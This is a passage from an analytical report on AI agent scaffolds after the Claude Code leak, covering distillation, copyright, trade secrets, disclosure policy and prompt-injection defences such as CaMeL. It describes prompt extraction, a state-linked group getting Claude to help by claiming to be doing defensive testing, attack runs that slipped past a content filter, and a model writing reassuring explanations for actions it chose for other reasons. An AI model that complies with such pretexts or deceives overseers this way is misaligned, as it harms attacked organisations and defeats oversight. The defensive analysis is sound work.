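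Similar designs can also arise independently. Barbaste and colleagues describe LangChain as having developed many of the same conventions on its own for its scaffold, Deep Agents, including skills, sub-agents and a task list. Anthropic gave away some of the most widely shared features. Nine of the eleven systems support its skills format, and eight support MCP, which Anthropic also created.

Claw Code is the clearest case of copying from the leak itself. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, reports that Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer known for unusually heavy use of Claude Code, rewrote the program's core architecture. The post also counts more than 41,500 forks (linked copies on GitHub) of the leaked code. Making a fork takes one click, so the count is a much better measure of curiosity than of use.

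Claw Code shows how quickly one person can turn leaked source into a new program, but it is weaker evidence of harm to Anthropic's business. A rewritten client still needs a model, and people who want an open scaffold already have OpenCode, Pi and Codex. Large competitors also had practical reasons not to use the code. Codex is written in Rust and Claude Code in TypeScript, so OpenAI could not have pasted in much of the leaked code, and any close resemblance might have been used as evidence in court.

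### Product plans

Source code often contains features that users can't yet switch on, such as Claude Code's newer program for analysing commands. Competitors can learn from these features what a company is working on and roughly how far it has got, but not whether the company will release them or whether customers will want them.

This kind of information loses its value quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within weeks of the accidental disclosure that Nolan mentions, too soon for competitors to train a comparable model in response. Notice of a small interface feature is more useful, because a competitor with coding agents may be able to build its own version in days.

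Some of the details exposed by a leak are embarrassing as well as useful. The news site NCT mentioned "Anti-Distillation Traps and Undercover Mode" in the headline of its report on the leak. The traps are of more practical interest to competitors because knowing about them could help a company that trains on Claude's outputs.

### Why records of tool use are valuable

A finished patch shows what the answer was. A record of the agent's work also shows how it got there: which file it opened, what it changed, how a test failed and what it did next. Distillation can use each of those decisions as a separate training example. The student model receives the history up to a certain step, and training makes it more likely to produce the stronger model's next action:

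```
loss = − Σ log P(action at step n | history before step n)
```

The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each recorded action. The date bug took seven calls to the model, so its record would supply seven examples. One is the correction after the failed test, which a collection of finished patches would leave out. With coding records, the trainer can also run the project's tests and keep only the records that ended in a working program, instead of judging each one by hand.

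A leaked scaffold contains the tools' names and arguments, which help a competitor interpret such records and give the student model matching tools. But the scaffold contains no records, and anyone who logs the program's traffic can already see the tool definitions. The leak therefore saved little work for a company set on distillation.

Traps are an exception because they work only while they are secret. For example, a provider can plant a decoy, such as the description of a tool that doesn't exist. A student model trained on the records may learn to call the false tool, which makes the model less useful and is evidence of where its training data came from. A competitor who knows what the decoy looks like can remove it from the records with a simple filter. The provider then has to invent another, which is easiest if its server supplies the decoys and can change them without a new release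 of the client.

### Takedown notices

Anthropic first turned to copyright law. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a website a notice that it is hosting an infringing copy, and the website usually removes the copy to avoid liability. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Anthropic's notice focused on one repository and nearly 100 named forks of it.

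GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, roughly 80 times as many as the notice had named. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reports that these included legitimate forks of code Anthropic had published itself. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one belonging to the developer Theo that contained only a proposed edit to a skill and no leaked code. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA. Anthropic said the wider removal was an accident and, according to NCT, withdrew most of it within hours.

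GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* says that if a notice leaves out some forks, GitHub will separate the network to avoid disabling them needlessly. This policy did not protect Theo's fork. Before sending a takedown notice, a company that publishes part of its scaffold should therefore check whether the leaked copies share a fork network with its public code.

Even a precise takedown notice doesn't remove every copy. Some copies are on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedowns, according to wshoffner.dev, and a copy was still circulating in July. But a notice also makes the owner's objection public, which may matter more to an established competitor than to an anonymous one, because a company with lawyers and investors is unlikely to build a product on code that the owner has already claimed.

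### Copyright in a rewrite made with AI

US copyright protects the way a program is written, including much of its detailed structure, but not the ideas or methods behind it. A competitor may learn from a scaffold to check deny rules before allow rules and write its own code to do the same. Translating the original line by line into another programming language is much riskier, because a translation is normally a derivative work that needs the owner's permission.

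Software companies traditionally reduce this risk with a clean room. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. AI could speed up both steps. But if someone gives a model the leaked source and asks for the same program in another language, there is no such separation, even if the result looks very different. The legal risk of a rewrite like Claw Code therefore depends on what went into the model and how much of the original's expression the rewrite reproduces.

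Anthropic's copyright in the original Claude Code might also be weak in any parts that a model wrote with little human direction, because US law requires a human author. The blog's title raises this possibility with "may not own it". But weak copyright in those parts wouldn't mean that the whole program is free to copy. Engineers who choose, arrange and revise a model's code can have rights in what they contribute, though it is uncertain how much direction is enough. Builders who expect to rely on copyright can keep records of which people designed and edited the important parts.

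The publisher of a rewrite may also have trouble stopping others from copying it if a model did nearly all of the work.

### Trade secrets after publication

US trade-secret law can protect ideas and methods that copyright doesn't cover, but only while they are secret. The owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it must have value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product is normally a proper means.

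Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, point out that the source code of compiled software can remain a trade secret after the program is on sale. Before the leak, Anthropic could have argued this for Claude Code's comments and original structure. The argument would have been harder to make for the prompts, which were in the package as plain text.

Accidental publication weakens a trade secret claim further. The law can hold someone liable for knowingly using a secret that was disclosed by mistake, but only if it is still secret. That may help an owner who recovers a misdirected file the same day, but it helps much less once thousands of people have copied the file and researchers have published analyses of it. Anthropic's server-side software was not in the leak, so its trade secret status should not have changed.

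A company that sues a competitor needs evidence of what the competitor did. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired its employees and encouraged them to take confidential information, including source code. The judge found that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The case did not involve a leaked scaffold, but a company whose only evidence was that a competitor's scaffold resembled its own would have similar trouble proving its claim.

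### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

The closest case on prompt extraction is a lawsuit that OpenEvidence filed against its competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. OpenEvidence makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions. In its complaint, it accused Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie of repeatedly trying to make the system reveal its prompt and the examples in it. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) adds that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get access. The suit alleged misuse of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of contract.

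Pathway (2025) argued in a motion to dismiss that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret or shown that Pathway had misused one, and that the computer-fraud law didn't apply to a public website. According to JD Supra, Pathway's central defence, filed that June, was that putting questions to a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, whatever the questions are designed to reveal.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. OpenEvidence had hidden its prompt and restricted who could use the service, and using someone else's credentials looks much less like ordinary reverse engineering than asking an open chatbot a clever question does. But if a few questions can recover a prompt, it is hard to argue that others couldn't readily discover it. Gershenson and Pope raise the same problem for information other than prompts, asking what information, if any, AI can't readily ascertain.

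The Pathway case ended without a ruling on whether system prompts are trade secrets or whether competitors may extract them. Doximity, which also makes AI tools for doctors, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). In *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that OpenEvidence and Doximity had also settled.

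The quantity of data taken may also matter in distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeal in which the defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days. Anyone could request a single quote, but the court held that this alone did not make it lawful to take so many. A provider could argue that the same reasoning applies to millions of tool-use records, even though each was visible to the user who requested it.

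The law firm considers it unsettled whether otherwise lawful reverse engineering becomes misuse of a trade secret when it breaks a service's terms of use. The provider may also be able to sue for breach of contract, which doesn't require the information to be secret, but only against people who accepted the terms. A competitor who has never used the service and downloads a leaked scaffold from a stranger's repository hasn't accepted them.

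## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

The law gives an owner only partial help once a scaffold is public, so the owner has to decide in advance which parts to hide. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent questions. A company can therefore have a good commercial reason to hide a feature even if publishing it would make nobody less safe, but it needs a different argument if it calls the secrecy a security measure.

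### Three premises behind secrecy

The security argument for hiding part of a scaffold has three premises:

1. Knowing the details shortens an attack.
2. Attackers would not get the details otherwise.
3. Outside reviewers who see the details improve the defence by less than attackers gain.

Good evidence suggests that publishing details can speed up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported. But those disclosures described flaws, and a description of a flaw gives an attacker most of what they need, while a list of an agent's tools is much less useful.

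The classic objection to keeping a design secret is Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 article on military ciphers by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. Under this principle, only a cipher's key should have to stay secret, because users can easily change the key. An access token in a scaffold is like a key, because a builder who loses one can issue another in minutes. A deny rule that works only while attackers haven't read it is a design flaw, and replacing it means writing and distributing new code.

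Under Kerckhoffs's rule, designers should assume that attackers know how a system works, but they aren't obliged to publish it. A company can design its permission code as if attackers had read it and still keep the code private. The rule also doesn't refute the first premise, because real scaffolds contain mistakes that their designers don't know about, and readable code makes those mistakes easier to find.

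### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Attackers are more likely to learn unpublished details if they can try repeatedly, so secrecy works much better against a first attack than against later ones. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches can tell others where it is.

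An installed agent is easy to attack repeatedly because an attacker can test its permission rules on a private copy without appearing in the vendor's logs. The assumption that attackers lack the details is therefore mostly false for everything on the user's machine.

The case for secrecy is more plausible for some server-side controls. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record many intruders without revealing where it is. A monitor that only flags suspicious sessions for later review is like the camera. A classifier that blocks actions is closer to the pit, because each refusal gives the attacker some information about its threshold. Swire's remedy is to fill in old pits and dig new ones unpredictably, so that each attack is again like a first attack. A provider can change a classifier on its own server in this way, but a rule in the client stays the same until the user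 updates.

When Swire shared a later paper on a security mailing list, the security specialist Dave Aitel objected to the comparison with physical defence. Aitel (2004) asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and contrasted this with noticing that a chair has been stolen. His point weakens the idea that defenders learn from each attack, since they can't learn from attacks they don't notice. It also makes secrecy less attractive for client-side controls, because attackers can learn a great deal by practising on their own copies without the vendor learning anything.

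### Why openness can help both sides equally

The third premise, about outside reviewers, is the hardest to judge. In 2002 the security engineer Ross Anderson offered a surprising answer. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, used a standard model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it and remove the flaws they find. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that the next test will reveal a flaw is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that hiding the code makes every test λ times less effective:

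```
flaws left, as an open tester would find them:
    K / (t / λ) = λK / t
chance that an attacker's weaker test finds one:
    (1 / λ) × (λK / t) = K / t
```

If closing the code makes flaws ten times harder to find (λ = 10), 10,000 hours of testing achieve what 1,000 hours would have achieved with open code. Defenders leave more flaws behind, but attackers also work at a tenth of the speed, and the two effects cancel out. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that some people took this to mean that open systems are never better. He had meant it as a starting point for finding out what makes an open or closed system better in a particular case.

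One such case is a company whose staff test with the source code while attackers work without it. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source would do far more testing than a few dozen employees. AI agents weaken that argument because a company can now have them read its code for thousands of hours before release, so inside testing may remain a large share of the total. This is a reason to keep server-side code closed. It is a weaker reason to keep an installed program's source closed, since attackers can run agents on the package too.

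Other departures from the ideal case count against secrecy. Anderson's team found that vendors often kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only under public pressure. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Such delays are easier when outsiders can't read the source code.

Open code doesn't guarantee careful review. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and Anderson doubted that they would examine dull components as closely as a hostile government might. A scaffold's login and start-up code is one such component. Hard-to-find flaws favour attackers whether the code is open or closed. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them, while a defender who has searched for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of having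 already found it. For flaws like these, effort is better directed at a sandbox than at secrecy or review.

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. The scaffold examples in the table are additions to Swire's model.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: tool names already in the documentation | Open source: permission code that attackers can already test |
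| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the location of a decoy | Information sharing: details of an unrepaired flaw |

Information in the last cell should go to the people who can fix the flaw before it goes to everyone. Swire concludes that public disclosure is most useful to defenders when there are many independent users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no authority that can make them adopt a better defence. A vendor that automatically updates every copy of its agent has that authority and can fix many problems quietly. The maintainers of an open scaffold that thousands of companies have modified don't have it, so they have to tell everyone.

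### A race with invented numbers

A simple race between attackers and defenders shows what the third premise requires. Suppose attackers would find a certain flaw at an average rate of once a year, and defenders would find it three times as fast. If both search independently and at a steady rate, the chance that attackers find it first is:

```
a / (a + d) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

a = attackers' rate per year, d = defenders' rate per year
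```

However, users aren't safe when a defender finds the flaw. They are safe when they have installed the fix. If that takes a further time *T*, attackers can still find the flaw in the meantime:

```
P(attackers find it before the fix is installed)
    = a / (a + d) + d / (a + d) × (1 − e^(−aT))
```

The last column of the table assumes that *T* is one month. All of the rates are invented.

| Effect of exposure | *a* | *d* | Attackers find the flaw first | Attackers find it before the fix is installed |
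|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% | 31% |
| Both search twice as fast | 2 | 6 | 25% | 37% |
| Attackers four times as fast, defenders twice | 4 | 6 | 40% | 57% |
| Attackers twice as fast, defenders three times | 2 | 9 | 18% | 31% |

If exposure speeds up both sides equally, attackers are still first 25% of the time, as Anderson's model would suggest. But repair still takes a month, so the chance of an attack before the fix rises from 31% to 37%. In this example, defenders have to search three times as fast to offset attackers searching twice as fast. If users had the fix within a week, the figures in the first two rows would be 26% and 28%, so equal exposure would add little risk.

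A builder who plans to publish permission code should therefore work on fast updates first. Measurements of *a* and *d* before and after exposure would also help, but nobody has made them for a scaffold. The flaws researchers reported after the Claude Code leak show that both rates can rise, but not which rose more.

### What readers of a benchmark need to know

Secrecy also makes research harder to interpret, because a benchmark score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Zhang and colleagues propose that every result for an agent come with a Harness Card that covers seven layers. The last column of the table summarises their example card, which describes the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment.

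| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Environment, file and network access, limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list, format of descriptions, handling of errors | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, compaction, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, keyword search for five earlier ones |
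| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | Three attempts, return to one of three earlier states |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Tests, output checks, error detection | Self-checks, full output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permission rules, handling of secrets, human approval | Tool permissions based mainly on a list of allowed tools |

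This card would help a reader see why two scores differ, but it would give an attacker very little useful information. It isn't enough to reproduce the experiment, so Zhang and colleagues provide a longer specification for that purpose. Secrecy and openness therefore conflict less for evaluation than for source code.

Evaluators who publish such a card can either run every model in the same scaffold or vary both the model and the scaffold, as Zhang and colleagues did. Varying both needn't be expensive, since their three-by-three experiment cost about $216 in model fees.

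One objection is that everyone could agree on a standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this for comparing models, but point out that any standard suits some models better than others and leaves out improvements companies make to their own scaffolds. They also acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a company from choosing the scaffold that makes its model look best. Reporting the model's score in a shared scaffold alongside its score in the company's own would make this easier to spot.

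*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar document called HarnessCard, with nine required fields and two recommended ones. Its most useful addition for companies is a rule that lets the owner of a proprietary scaffold describe it in more general terms, as long as the owner states what was left out. But the paper sets no minimum level of detail, so a company could write "proprietary safeguards" and claim to have complied. At the least, a card should include anything that could change the score, such as limits on steps and spending, retries, the tools available and any help from people during the run.

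He and colleagues also looked at which parts of a scaffold published work emphasises. Governance was a main subject in 5 of 38 papers and benchmarks (13%), compared with 9 of 25 engineering notes, protocols and technical articles (36%). They selected these works themselves, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. Still, the difference suggests that a builder who reads only academic papers will miss much of what practitioners have written about permissions and approvals.

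### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 kinds of information about each agent, including eight on safety and evaluation.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents whose developers published the scaffold's code | 7 of 30 |
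| Agents with scores on capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with a safety report on the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with no published internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on outside testing | 23 of 30 |

An agent with public source code may have little published safety information, while a closed one may have a lot. Staufer and colleagues found that Claude Code, a closed product, was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, had open code, but they found no documented way to stop either one once it was running. A specialist could search the code for a way, but most users need it documented.

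The gaps also varied by product type. Information was missing from 66% of the safety fields for agents that automate business processes, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. In many business products, the customer builds the final agent from the vendor's parts and sets its limits, so neither party can easily evaluate the whole agent.

The Index measures disclosure, not safety. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and an empty field may mean that a company did the work but didn't publish it. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Even so, the figures weaken the idea that companies stay silent mainly to protect themselves from attackers, because knowing how many tests a company ran, or that an outside firm ran them, would do little to help an attacker.

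### Christiano's argument for sharing

Publishing what agents can do may also affect how fast they improve. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that researchers should publish evaluation methods, results and agents' strengths and weaknesses. He also accepted releasing small improvements to an agent's design if they were hard to separate from the results.

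Christiano gave two main reasons why this could reduce the risks of powerful AI. First, an agent that works in steps people can read is easier to oversee than a single model that does the same work internally. Second, if developers neglect scaffolding, existing models will have abilities that nobody has noticed. Someone could later unlock many of these at once, leaving governments and other companies little time to respond.

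One objection to the case for disclosure is that impressive results attract money and talent, which could bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano accepted that disclosure might increase investment but thought the benefits were larger. Another objection is that readable steps are useful only if they reflect how the model reaches its decisions. A model could learn to write a reassuring explanation for an action it chose for other reasons.

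His case for publishing test results has held up better than his case for publishing design improvements. Free scaffolds now perform nearly as well as commercial ones on several benchmarks, so publishing another design probably does little to speed up progress or prevent a sudden jump. Test results remain scarce, as the Index shows, and regulators and customers can't easily produce their own.

### Scaffolds built for attack

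An attack scaffold is a scaffold built to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It needs separate treatment because anyone who downloads it gets a working tool, not just information about a product's defences. Security teams can use the same tool to test their own systems, so refusing to publish it also has a downside.

Researchers faced this choice as early as 2024, when Richard Fang and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent based on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions. They withheld the prompts at OpenAI's request. The scaffold had only 91 lines of code, so withholding them probably wouldn't have delayed a skilled programmer for long, but it did make the result harder to check. The agent could search the web, and readers couldn't easily tell whether it had worked out an attack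 or found a published one.

A real campaign soon showed that skilled attackers depend little on published designs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had built its own framework around Claude Code and tried to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got Claude to cooperate partly by claiming to be doing defensive security testing.

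The campaign happened months before the Claude Code leak, so the group didn't need the leaked source. Well-funded attackers therefore seem able to get the details they need without publication. The campaign is much weaker evidence about people with little skill, for whom a finished scaffold could save weeks of work. It also shows that a provider can watch for misuse of its model no matter who wrote the scaffold, because the scaffold still has to call the model. That protection disappears if the attackers run an open model on their own machines.

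The security company Lasso tested how much the scaffold affects an attacking model. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, Lasso ran five models in two scaffolds, LangChain's open-source deepagents and Anthropic's closed Claude Agent SDK. Each of the ten combinations attempted 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The targets were simulated applications in fields such as finance and healthcare, and the missions included extracting hidden prompts and private data.

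The two scaffolds did about equally well when averaged over all five models, but results for individual models could differ greatly between them. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents, averaging 14.3 turns per attack, but only once in the Claude Agent SDK, where it averaged a single turn. The main cause was the software that translated between Anthropic's message format and Kimi's. An attacker who connected a different model to a vendor's leaked scaffold could run into the same problem, so the leaked scaffold may be less useful to them than a free one designed to work with any model.

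Lasso also found that a content filter stopped about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks sent through deepagents, but none sent on the same four missions through the other scaffold, which formatted its requests differently. Defenders can learn from this general finding to test their filters with more than one format, and publishing it doesn't give anyone an attack tool.

The test is limited evidence about hacking, because Lasso gave the attackers only one tool, for sending messages to the target, and none of the missions involved breaking into a network. Its most useful lesson for researchers may be about scoring. If the attacking agents had graded themselves, Lasso would have reported a success rate of about 42% instead of the true 25%. Anyone who withholds an attack scaffold because of its high success rate should first check that the successes were real.

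Other researchers have published their tools. High Learning Rate's *Agent Systems Meet Real Tests* (2026) reports that PortSwigger, which makes software for testing websites, released HTTP Terminator with a 25-page technical paper. The program generated 30,000 variations on a known type of attack that exploits differences in how web servers determine where one request ends and the next begins. PortSwigger combined it with automatic checks, expert review and a restriction to authorised targets. Criminals can ignore that restriction, so whether release is justified depends on how many site owners use the tool to find and fix their own problems before criminals exploit them.

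Scaffolds can help defenders a great deal. The Agentic Engineer's *Issue #26* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put 45 agents in a sandbox with a shared forum. Together they found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for agents working alone. Attackers could copy this setup, so a sensible order is to use the scaffold on important software, wait for the fixes, publish the results, and only then consider publishing the scaffold.

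### What vendors have chosen

The main vendors have drawn the line in different places.

| Vendor | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Codex CLI | Client code and bundled prompts | Server-side software, including part of compaction |
| Google | Code of Gemini CLI | Code of its successor, Antigravity CLI |
| DeepSeek | Code of its scaffold, under the permissive MIT licence | Whatever operators add to their own versions |
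| Anthropic, Claude Code | Documentation, default classifier rules, some error rates | Client source, except through leaks, and the classifier itself |

These policies are easier to understand if Swire's two questions are considered separately. OpenAI sells access to its models, so a free client can bring in customers even if competitors copy it. Publishing the client also adds little security risk, because users could inspect the installed program anyway.

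Google can keep competitors from reading the code for new features by making Antigravity CLI closed source, and this advantage grows as the program diverges from the open-source Gemini CLI. The security benefit is smaller because Antigravity CLI still runs on users' machines, and outsiders can no longer read the code and propose fixes. The change itself doesn't show that Google considered the open version less secure.

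DeepSeek went furthest in publishing its scaffold. Hyrax, a vendor's blog, reports that the scaffold works with models from several providers and that users can replace any part of it, including the agent loop. The scaffold gained more than 33,000 stars on GitHub within hours. Stars measure interest, not use, but a free scaffold like this is an easy choice for companies that want to avoid depending on one vendor.

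DeepSeek's safe-use policy also warns that the agent may carry out commands embedded in content, even if they conflict with the user's task. Attackers already know about prompt injection, so they learn little from the warning, but companies that read it can add a sandbox before installing the agent. Publishing the code doesn't by itself make the scaffold safe. Users can replace every part, so a security reviewer has to examine the version a company runs, including its plug-ins, as well as the published code.

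### A choice for each part

Different parts of a scaffold need different disclosure policies. The choices below assume a commercial agent with a client on the user's machine and some controls on a server. Passwords and access keys should never be published.

| Part | Choice | Reason | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Publish | Users can log them, and evaluators need them to interpret scores | Withhold decoys and the names of internal services |
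| System prompt | Publish, with a date and version | Users can often extract it or read it on disk, and an official text corrects false copies | Keep hard-won lessons on the server if they have commercial value, but expect some to get out |
| Permission code | Publish once outside experts have reviewed it and updates reach users quickly | Attackers can already test the installed copy, and more defenders can find mistakes | Delay if fixes take weeks to reach users |
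| Classifier thresholds | Keep secret and change them from time to time; publish error rates and the kinds of action blocked | Exact values help attackers tune their attempts and give users little | Share them with outside testers under an agreement |
| Unreleased features | Keep secret, and leave them out of the shipped program | The reason is commercial, and unused code can still contain flaws | Publish early if a feature changes permissions and needs outside review |
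| Attack scaffolds | Publish results and defences; limit the working tool to vetted testers | A stranger could use the tool immediately | Release it if similar tools are already free and defenders have had time to fix what it finds |

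## Preparing for exposure and responding to a leak

A company should design every client-side part of its scaffold as if the source were already public, whatever it chooses to publish. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to agents, and the Claude Code leak showed how suddenly private source can become public. Most of the work is finding the limits that depend on the source staying secret.

### Designing for readers of the source

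Credentials and access rights should stay out of prompts. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software risks, advises builders in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who learns of it can try to talk the model past it, but knowing the limit doesn't help if the bank's payment server enforces it. OWASP therefore considers the misplaced control a bigger problem than the disclosure. A password in a prompt is more urgent because anyone who reads it can use it at once.

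Limits on what an agent can do belong in code outside the model. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested this with simulated customer-service agents that had the company's policy in their system prompts. In airline work, 66.3% of the calls that changed data broke the policy. When a separate program checked each call against fixed rules before running it, the share fell to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The starting airline figure is 36.8% if the rule about asking for confirmation is read less strictly. The checks also reduced the number of airline calls that changed data from 353 to 116, but the agents didn't complete fewer tasks.

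Rules need testing too. Yu and colleagues had a model turn the written policies into rules, then ran automatic tests that repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules as unworkable. One candidate blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that handled the login. A builder should therefore replay ordinary sessions against each new rule to see what legitimate work it would block.

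Each tool should have only the access its job requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders can use an account that can read only the current customer's orders. If some tasks need wider access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with its own minimal rights. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief describes several ways developers already limit access. Some let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, or run the agent in a "logged out" mode without their credentials. Some also keep directories of vetted tools, and companies can test other tools in a sandbox before giving them real data. Revoking access after every task would be safer, but an agent that updates a calendar every morning would then need permission every morning.

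Finally, the scaffold should refuse a call when it can't complete a check:

```
def allowed(call):
    try:
        return check(call, time_limit=2) == "allow"
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The scaffold runs a call only if the checking service returns a clear "allow". A timeout, a crash or an unexpected answer blocks the call, whereas Claude Code's flaw with very long commands made it ask the user instead of refusing. Blocking by default means that an outage of the checking service can stop the agent. A builder can reduce the disruption by letting the agent keep reading harmless material while the scaffold refuses anything that changes data or sends it out.

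The Frontier Model Forum accepts that fixed limits alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful, and expects developers to add classifiers and human approval. It also warns that approval requests can create an "illusion of oversight" if people click through them. Fixed limits should therefore cover the actions where a mistake would be unacceptable to the company, and approval requests should be rare enough for people to read them.

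### How CaMeL keeps data from changing the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds these ideas into the agent's structure. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program, here slightly simplified:

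```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: meeting tomorrow")
```

A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools. The planning model never sees the email or the extracted address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, that instruction can't add a step, because the program was complete before the agent opened the email.

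Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023, but it leaves a gap. The hostile email could still persuade the quarantined model to return the attacker's address in place of Bob's, and the reminder would go to the attacker. CaMeL closes the gap by running the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to every value:

| Value | Origin | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | The mailbox | Untrusted |
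| `address` | Extracted from `email` | Untrusted |
| Text of the reminder | The user's request | Trusted |

DeepMind calls these tags capabilities. They can also record who may read a piece of data. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In this example, the policy lets the agent email a known address but requires it to ask the user before emailing any other.

An attacker who reads CaMeL's source learns which data flows it refuses, but not how to add a step to the program. The defence doesn't rely on secrecy, unlike MELON, which attackers beat more often once they knew how it worked. A leak could still reveal mistakes in CaMeL's interpreter or policies.

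### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Yu and colleagues report that in the main configuration of CaMeL's own evaluation on AgentDojo, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. The loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote an older completion figure of 67%.

Several later tests found a much larger penalty. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) ran CaMeL in its strictest mode on 96 AgentDojo tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted version on 97 tasks.

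| Test | Tasks completed in the comparison run | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's own evaluation | 84%, undefended | 77% |
| *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* | 86.5%, undefended | 36.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 66.7%, CaMeL without policy checks | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | 60.8%, the rival defence | 29.9% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the last three of these tests with its checks fully on. The banking result has a margin of error of about 27 points either way because it covers only 16 tasks, but the other two results are in the same direction.

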